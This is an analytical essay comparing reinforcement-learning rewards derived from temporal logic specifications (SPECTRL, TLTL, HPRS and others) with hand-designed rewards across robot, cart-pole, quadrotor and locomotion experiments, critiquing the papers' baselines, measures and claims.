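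- **Equal tuning.** A hand-designed reward has weights to tune. A derived reward has scales, target sizes and constants such as C_u and C_l. The learning algorithm also has settings, which may suit one reward better than the other.
- **Two measures of success.** The experimenters should check the specification and also something that neither reward uses, such as lap time or the number of falls. Average reward is no use because each reward has its own scale. The specification's score favors the policy that trained on it, and even the satisfaction probability favors the derived reward if the formula omits something that the user cares about.

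### SPECTRL's seven tasks

The 2019 experiments use the robot in the plane, with its 40 steps and 7 units of fuel. Each step burns 0.1 times the robot's speed times its distance from the vertical axis, so moving at speed 1 along x = 5 costs half a unit. Every task requires the robot to stay out of O = [4, 6] × [4, 6]:

```
1   reach (5,10)
2   reach (5,10), with fuel > 0 throughout
3   reach (5,10); (5,0)
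4   reach (5,10) or (10,0); then (10,10)
5   reach (5,10); (5,0); (10,0)
6   reach (5,10); (5,0); (10,0); (10,10)
7   reach (5,10); (5,0); (10,0); (10,10); (0,0)
```

Going around O on the left uses about 4 units of fuel, so the fuel limit in task 2 mainly forces the robot to stop once it arrives. The paper's opening example, the round trip with limited fuel, is not among the seven tasks.

Jothimurugan and colleagues compared SPECTRL with three baselines, training each method five times on each task. The first baseline, TLTL, uses the score of the whole run as the reward and learns with the same random search as SPECTRL. The second, the constrained cross-entropy method, is a learning algorithm that takes the objective and the safety constraints separately. The third is SPECTRL without shaping, which gives unfinished runs a reward of −∞.

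SPECTRL's satisfaction probability came close to 100% in all five training runs on tasks 1 to 5, and in four of the five on tasks 6 and 7. TLTL did about as well on tasks 1, 3 and 4 in at least some runs, but it learned more slowly on tasks 1 and 4. The cross-entropy method did worse on task 2, which added the fuel limit. TLTL and the cross-entropy method both did poorly on tasks 5 to 7.

The plots drop the best and worst of the five runs and show the average and standard deviation of the other three, which hides the failed run on tasks 6 and 7. For example, runs ending at 0%, 98%, 99%, 99% and 100% average 79% with a standard deviation of 44 points, but the middle three average 99% with a standard deviation below 1 point. The paper's claim that SPECTRL solves every task with a success rate of at least 97% therefore describes the training runs that worked. Five runs are too few to show how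 often training works, since even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate for training of 55%.

The result for task 7 doesn't fit the published settings. Ignoring noise, the robot moves at most 1 unit per step along each axis, and it has to come strictly within distance 1 of each goal. Even without obstacles, it needs at least 10 steps to reach (5, 10), 9 to return to (5, 0), 4 to reach (10, 0), 9 to reach (10, 10) and 9 to reach (0, 0). That is 41 steps in total, but the robot has only 40. Noise can occasionally save a step, but not in nearly every run. The experiment probably used a longer horizon for this task or differed from the description in some other way.

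### What those baselines test

None of the three baselines is a hand-designed reward, and each tests something different.

The version of SPECTRL without shaping gives the cleanest comparison because it uses the same monitor, networks and learner. It can't learn until random search finds a policy that reaches a final monitor state, which becomes less likely with every added subtask. The comparison is good evidence that partial credit helps, but a hand-designed reward would normally give partial credit too.

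TLTL and the cross-entropy method each use one network whose only input is the robot's state, so they cannot distinguish the two visits to (5, 0) in task 5. Tasks 5 to 7 therefore test memory at least as much as reward. SPECTRL also has more capacity on these tasks. Based on the published layer sizes, its ten networks for task 7 contain about 13,000 weights, while each baseline's single network has just under 3,000.

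Tasks 1, 2 and 4 need no memory, so they are a better test of the reward. On tasks 1 and 4, the gap to TLTL was mostly in learning speed. TLTL may have had trouble with task 2 because of how its score combines distance and fuel. A robot that moves at speed 1 along x = 5 for all 40 steps ends with −13 units of fuel, while one that never moves is 10 units from its goal and scores −9, so the learner can raise its score by standing still.

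Jothimurugan and colleagues also tested cart-pole, a standard simulated task in which a cart has to balance a pole. In their version, which used continuous actions, the cart had to move right to position 0.5 and return to 0 while the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical. In curves averaged over three runs, SPECTRL learned this, TLTL learned it more slowly, and the cross-entropy method did not learn it. TLTL may have managed without memory because the state includes the cart's velocity, which usually shows whether the cart is on its way out or back.

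### The reviewers' objections

The three NeurIPS reviewers of the SPECTRL paper by Jothimurugan and colleagues raised several of these points. One doubted that SPECTRL lets reinforcement learning solve any new problems, because the tasks were simple and TLTL already had results on a real robot arm. That reviewer also wanted error bars, more baselines and harder tasks that need memory. Another asked whether a recurrent network, which can learn to remember, could replace the monitor. The third pointed out that the cart-pole experiment had no baselines.

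The reviewers' comments are the only record of the authors' replies. According to them, the authors explained how SPECTRL differs from reward machines, which the submitted version had not discussed, and clarified the cart-pole environment. The third reviewer then raised the paper's score but still asked for the cart-pole baselines. The published version includes them, along with error bars, a discussion of reward machines and a link to the code. It does not include a recurrent policy, a TLTL policy with memory or a hand-designed reward.

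The request for a recurrent policy matters because, if such a policy could solve tasks 5 to 7 when trained on the TLTL score, the user wouldn't need the monitor. It would probably have difficulty, since the TLTL score gives little credit for finished subtasks and memory doesn't change that, but this would have to be tested.

### Tests on an arm and a toaster

Li and colleagues compared TLTL with hand-designed rewards that they wrote and tuned themselves. They used a simulated three-joint arm that moves in a plane, with noise in its velocity commands. In the easier task, the arm has to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the harder task, it has to visit three goals in order among three obstacles. They trained policies on each reward with four random seeds, for 200 rounds on the easier task and 500 on the harder one.

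One hand-designed reward uses fixed values, and the other is a weighted sum of distances. Li and colleagues searched a grid of weights for the second and reported the best result. They also trained on the hand-designed rewards with a second learning algorithm that uses the reward at each step, which TLTL cannot do because its score arrives only at the end of an episode. This improved the results with the hand-designed rewards only slightly.

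On the single-goal task, policies trained on the tuned sum of distances learned about as well as those trained on TLTL. On the three-goal task, TLTL did much better, and policies trained on the fixed-value reward learned nothing useful. A difference in memory is unlikely to explain the gap, because Li and colleagues kept a record of visited goals for the hand-designed rewards, and all the policies had separate parameters for every time step.

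However, the measure favors TLTL, because Li and colleagues scored every policy by its TLTL robustness, which only the TLTL policy was trained on. The three-goal formula also requires the arm, once inside a goal, to be outside that goal from the next step on. The sum of distances has no such rule, so its policies can lose points for breaking a rule they weren't trained to follow. Breaking this rule alone can make a run fail, but it can't push the score below −0.2.

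The sum of distances is also a weak baseline. It rewards the arm for moving ever farther from the obstacles and, on the three-goal task, for distance from goals it isn't yet meant to reach. An experienced designer would penalize the arm only when it is near an obstacle.

The toast-placing task on the real two-armed robot has a better measure, because Li and colleagues ran ten trials with each finished policy. The TLTL policy succeeded in all ten, and the policy from the hand-designed reward failed because it didn't learn when to open the gripper. Ten successes in ten trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, but the gap between the two policies is too large to be luck.

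The formula for the hand-designed reward suggests why it failed. The reward penalizes an open gripper until the hand comes within 3 centimeters of the toaster slot, and then penalizes a closed one. A hand that hovers just outside that distance with its gripper shut incurs no gripper penalty, but if it moves closer without having learned to open the gripper, it incurs the largest possible penalty at every remaining step. The two-goal example had the same fault, because reaching q made the reward drop. A bonus for reaching the slot might have fixed the problem, so the failure is stronger evidence against this one reward, which a few people tuned by hand, than against hand-designed rewards in general.

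### Cart-pole and a quadrotor

*Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2019) derives a reward for every step by scoring short stretches of the run against a signal temporal logic formula, instead of scoring the whole run at the end. Each experiment used the same learning algorithm and settings for the derived and the hand-designed reward.

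For cart-pole, the usual reward is 1 for each step in which the pole stays within 12 degrees and the cart within 2 units of the center, and −10 otherwise. A policy can earn the full reward while the cart slowly drifts to one side. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh wrote a stricter formula, in which the pole stays within 2 degrees, the cart stays within half a unit, and the cart repeatedly slows almost to a stop. They measured how long each policy kept the pole up, to a maximum of 500 steps. The policy trained with the derived reward began to balance the pole for longer early in training. The comparison is fair because balancing time is close to what the usual reward rewards and doesn't depend on the formula's own score.

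The other task was to fly a simulated quadrotor to a random point. The hand-designed reward, taken from another team's work on quadrotors, is a weighted sum of penalties for distance, tilt, rotation and speed. The formula requires the quadrotor to get within 5 centimeters of the goal within 5 seconds and to rotate no faster than 5 degrees per second.

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh write that the derived reward works "just as well" and, a few lines later, that it performs "much better". Their plot can't settle this, because it shows each policy's own reward, rescaled to fit on one axis, and not how often either drone reached its goal. The stretches they scored are also only 100 steps long, or half a second at 200 steps per second. In practice, the reward therefore covered only half a second at a time, not five, and worked much like the distance penalty in the hand-designed reward.

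### HPRS on eight tasks

Berducci and colleagues ran the largest comparison, testing HPRS against the expert-designed reward for each of eight simulated tasks. HPRS builds a potential from safety, target and comfort requirements. They trained ten policies per method and task, ran each policy 50 times, and counted the runs in which the robot met all the safety requirements and reached its target. They also re-implemented Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's method, a plain weighted sum with one term per requirement, and TLTL.

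Berducci and colleagues tuned SAC (soft actor-critic) under each environment's original reward. For the two legged robots, an ant and a humanoid, they used PPO with settings that others had already tuned for those tasks. These settings favored the expert rewards. The lunar lander's expert reward was probably at a disadvantage, however, because they had added an obstacle near the landing pad and the reward was probably written for the easier task without it.

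The most recent comparison uses a simulated four-legged robot. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) derives a reward from signal temporal logic constraints for safety, leg timing, speed and motor limits, and trains a policy on it with PPO. It compares this approach with hand-crafted rewards, an oracle that switches between expert policies, and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward. The paper reports that its policy followed speed commands reliably over the whole range and matched the intended gait for each speed much more consistently than the others. All of these rewards aim at following speed commands, but the formulas also specify the gait, so a hand-crafted reward with no gait term would be expected to do worse at matching it.

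The table gives all the measured comparisons. The percentages are the shares of runs that were safe and reached the target.

| Task | Derived reward | Hand-designed reward | Source of the hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, one goal (Li and colleagues) | about equal | about equal | same team, best of a grid |
| Arm, three goals in order | clearly higher score | lower score | same team, best of a grid |
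| Toast placing, real robot | 10 of 10 trials | failed | same team, tuned by hand |
| Cart-pole balancing (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh) | longer balancing early on | shorter | standard benchmark |
| Quadrotor | not comparable | not comparable | another team |
| Cart-pole with obstacle (Berducci and colleagues) | HPRS 87%, TLTL 0% | 78% | environment's experts |
| Lunar lander with obstacle | HPRS 91%, TLTL 0% | 72% | environment's experts |
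| Two-legged walker, flat ground | HPRS 96%, TLTL 45% | 99% | environment's experts |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | HPRS 85%, TLTL 0% | 29% | environment's experts |
| Car, one lap | HPRS 73%, TLTL 32% | 74% | environment's experts |
| Car, following another | HPRS 99%, TLTL 12% | 97% | environment's experts |
| Ant | HPRS 90%, TLTL 0% | 96% | environment's experts |
| Humanoid | HPRS 74%, TLTL 0% | 99% | environment's experts |
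| Four-legged robot (Atasever and colleagues) | closer match to the intended gait | weaker match | hand-crafted |

### How to read the HPRS results

Berducci and colleagues state that HPRS comes within 5% of the best method on every task, but this holds only for a combined score that also counts comfort. On reaching the target safely, HPRS trails the expert reward by 6 points on the ant and by 25 on the humanoid. An earlier version of the paper covered five of the eight tasks, and HPRS was never more than 3 points behind the expert reward on any of them. The expert reward's two clearest wins were on tasks the team added later.

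Averaged over the eight tasks, HPRS succeeded in 87% of runs and the expert rewards in 80.5%. The whole lead comes from the walker on rough ground, and without that task HPRS averages 87% and the expert rewards 88%. Berducci and colleagues limit their claim to the training budget they used, which was three million steps for that walker. The expert reward might catch up with more training, so the large gap on that task may reflect a difference in learning speed.

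The averages also don't show how the ten trained policies differ. A success rate of 74% on the humanoid could mean that every policy falls in about a quarter of its runs, or that seven policies nearly always succeed and three nearly always fail. The second case is much less of a problem for a user who can train ten policies and keep the best.

HPRS did better on comfort. Judging from the figures, successful runs on the ant met the comfort requirements about 49% of the time with HPRS and 24% with the expert reward. But Berducci and colleagues wrote these requirements, and only HPRS used them in training. The more informative test is to retrain HPRS without the comfort requirements. On the driving task, this reduced the share of steps with smooth commands from 70% to 32%, but raised the share above the minimum speed from 48% to 89%. This fits the earlier explanation that the small per-step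 remainder from discounting rewards comfort along the way.

TLTL did worse than the expert reward on all eight tasks and never reached the target on five of them. It was usually safe, for example in 98% of runs with the walker on rough ground, because a robot that hardly moves rarely breaks a safety rule. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's method failed to reach the target on seven of the eight tasks, although it had outperformed the usual reward on plain cart-pole. Berducci and colleagues attribute these failures to the way one dominant requirement can mask the others. They also warn that re-implementing other teams' methods makes full reproduction difficult, and researchers rarely implement a competitor's method as carefully as its developers did.

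The weighted sum did surprisingly well on the short tasks, succeeding in 90% of runs on cart-pole and 91% on the lander with every weight set to 1, about the same as HPRS. It succeeded in only 3% of runs with the walker on rough ground and 0% with the humanoid. A short task with few requirements may therefore need neither expert tuning nor an elaborate way of combining the scores.

### Reward, memory or decomposition

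In the comparisons with hand-designed rewards, the differences in performance come mostly from the reward. The HPRS tasks have a single target each, so a policy needs little memory of what it has done, and Li and colleagues gave all their policies the same dependence on time. The results depend mainly on how often the reward arrives and how it combines several requirements. HPRS and the expert rewards arrive at every step, while TLTL arrives once per run. A single reward per run is enough for the random search in the SPECTRL experiments and the policy search that Li and colleagues used, but it seems not to be enough for SAC or PPO on long runs.

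Memory explains most of SPECTRL's lead over TLTL on tasks 5 to 7, but it gives no advantage over a hand-designed reward whose author adds the right flags. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related distinction for reward machines, identifying at least three uses for giving the learner the machine's state, one of which is shaping. A designer could give the policy the state of SPECTRL's compiled monitor and write a reward by hand for each monitor state. Comparing this with SPECTRL's own shaping, using the same networks and learner, would show how much the automatic shaping helps. Neither the 2019 experiments nor the comparisons in the table include this test.

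TLTL, HPRS and Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's method each train one policy on one reward, so decomposition doesn't explain their results. The evidence that decomposition helps comes from DIRL, which trained a separate policy for each subtask and kept working on tasks where SPECTRL failed, but those experiments had no hand-designed baseline. A person could also split a task by hand and write a simple distance reward for each part, which is close to what DIRL does automatically for each edge of its task graph.

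### The work that a formula saves

None of the comparisons by Li, Balakrishnan, Berducci and their coauthors reports how many hours people spent on either kind of reward, so any estimate of the time saved has to be based on the work each method requires.

Reward weights are hard to choose because their effect on the trained policy is hard to see. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes robot training as sensitive to these weights, which makes them difficult to tune precisely. Each trial also requires a full training run. The toast task took 80 rounds of ten attempts, each about 6 seconds long, so testing one setting of the three weights took 80 minutes of robot motion. Trying three values of each weight would mean 27 settings and 36 hours. Li and colleagues ruled out an exhaustive search on the real robot for this reason. In a simulator that runs many copies in parallel, the same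 search may take an afternoon without supervision, so using the formula saves less time and effort.

Writing the predicates also takes work. For the car that has to complete a lap, the HPRS user writes seven requirements with five thresholds for comfort, such as the largest comfortable steering angle. The target requires a function that converts the car's position into the fraction of the lap completed. A hand-designed reward would also need this function as its main ingredient, since rewarding progress along the track is the obvious way to make the car finish. Here the formula spares the user from choosing weights, but the user still has to supply the most informative part of the reward.

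Thresholds are easier to choose than weights because they have physical meanings. An engineer can say whether 5 degrees per second is an acceptable rate of rotation. The hand-designed quadrotor reward multiplies the rotation rate by 0.0003, which has no such meaning by itself. But the choice of unit can act as a hidden weight, as it did with the robot's fuel, and Balakrishnan and Deshmukh name this as a drawback of their method.

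SPECTRL saves the most work when a user has many related tasks. Its seven tasks in the plane need only three scoring functions, for reaching a point, avoiding O and having fuel left. To get from task 3 to task 7, the user adds three goals to the formula, and the compiler adds the monitor states, registers and partial credit. The user may need to check the constants C_u and C_l again, but one generous choice can cover all seven tasks. With a hand-designed reward, the user would add a flag and a bonus for each new goal, then check again that no bonus makes a collision or an unfinished trip worthwhile.

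This saving depends on having a formula. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that where no formula or reward machine exists, someone has to build one before shaping can start, and calls this a "knowledge-engineering requirement". The formula for "go to q, come back and keep out of O" is nearly a transcription of the sentence, but for "walk like a healthy person", most of the work is finding the predicates. A designer who already has a reward that produces a good walk, as the humanoid's experts did, has little reason to switch.
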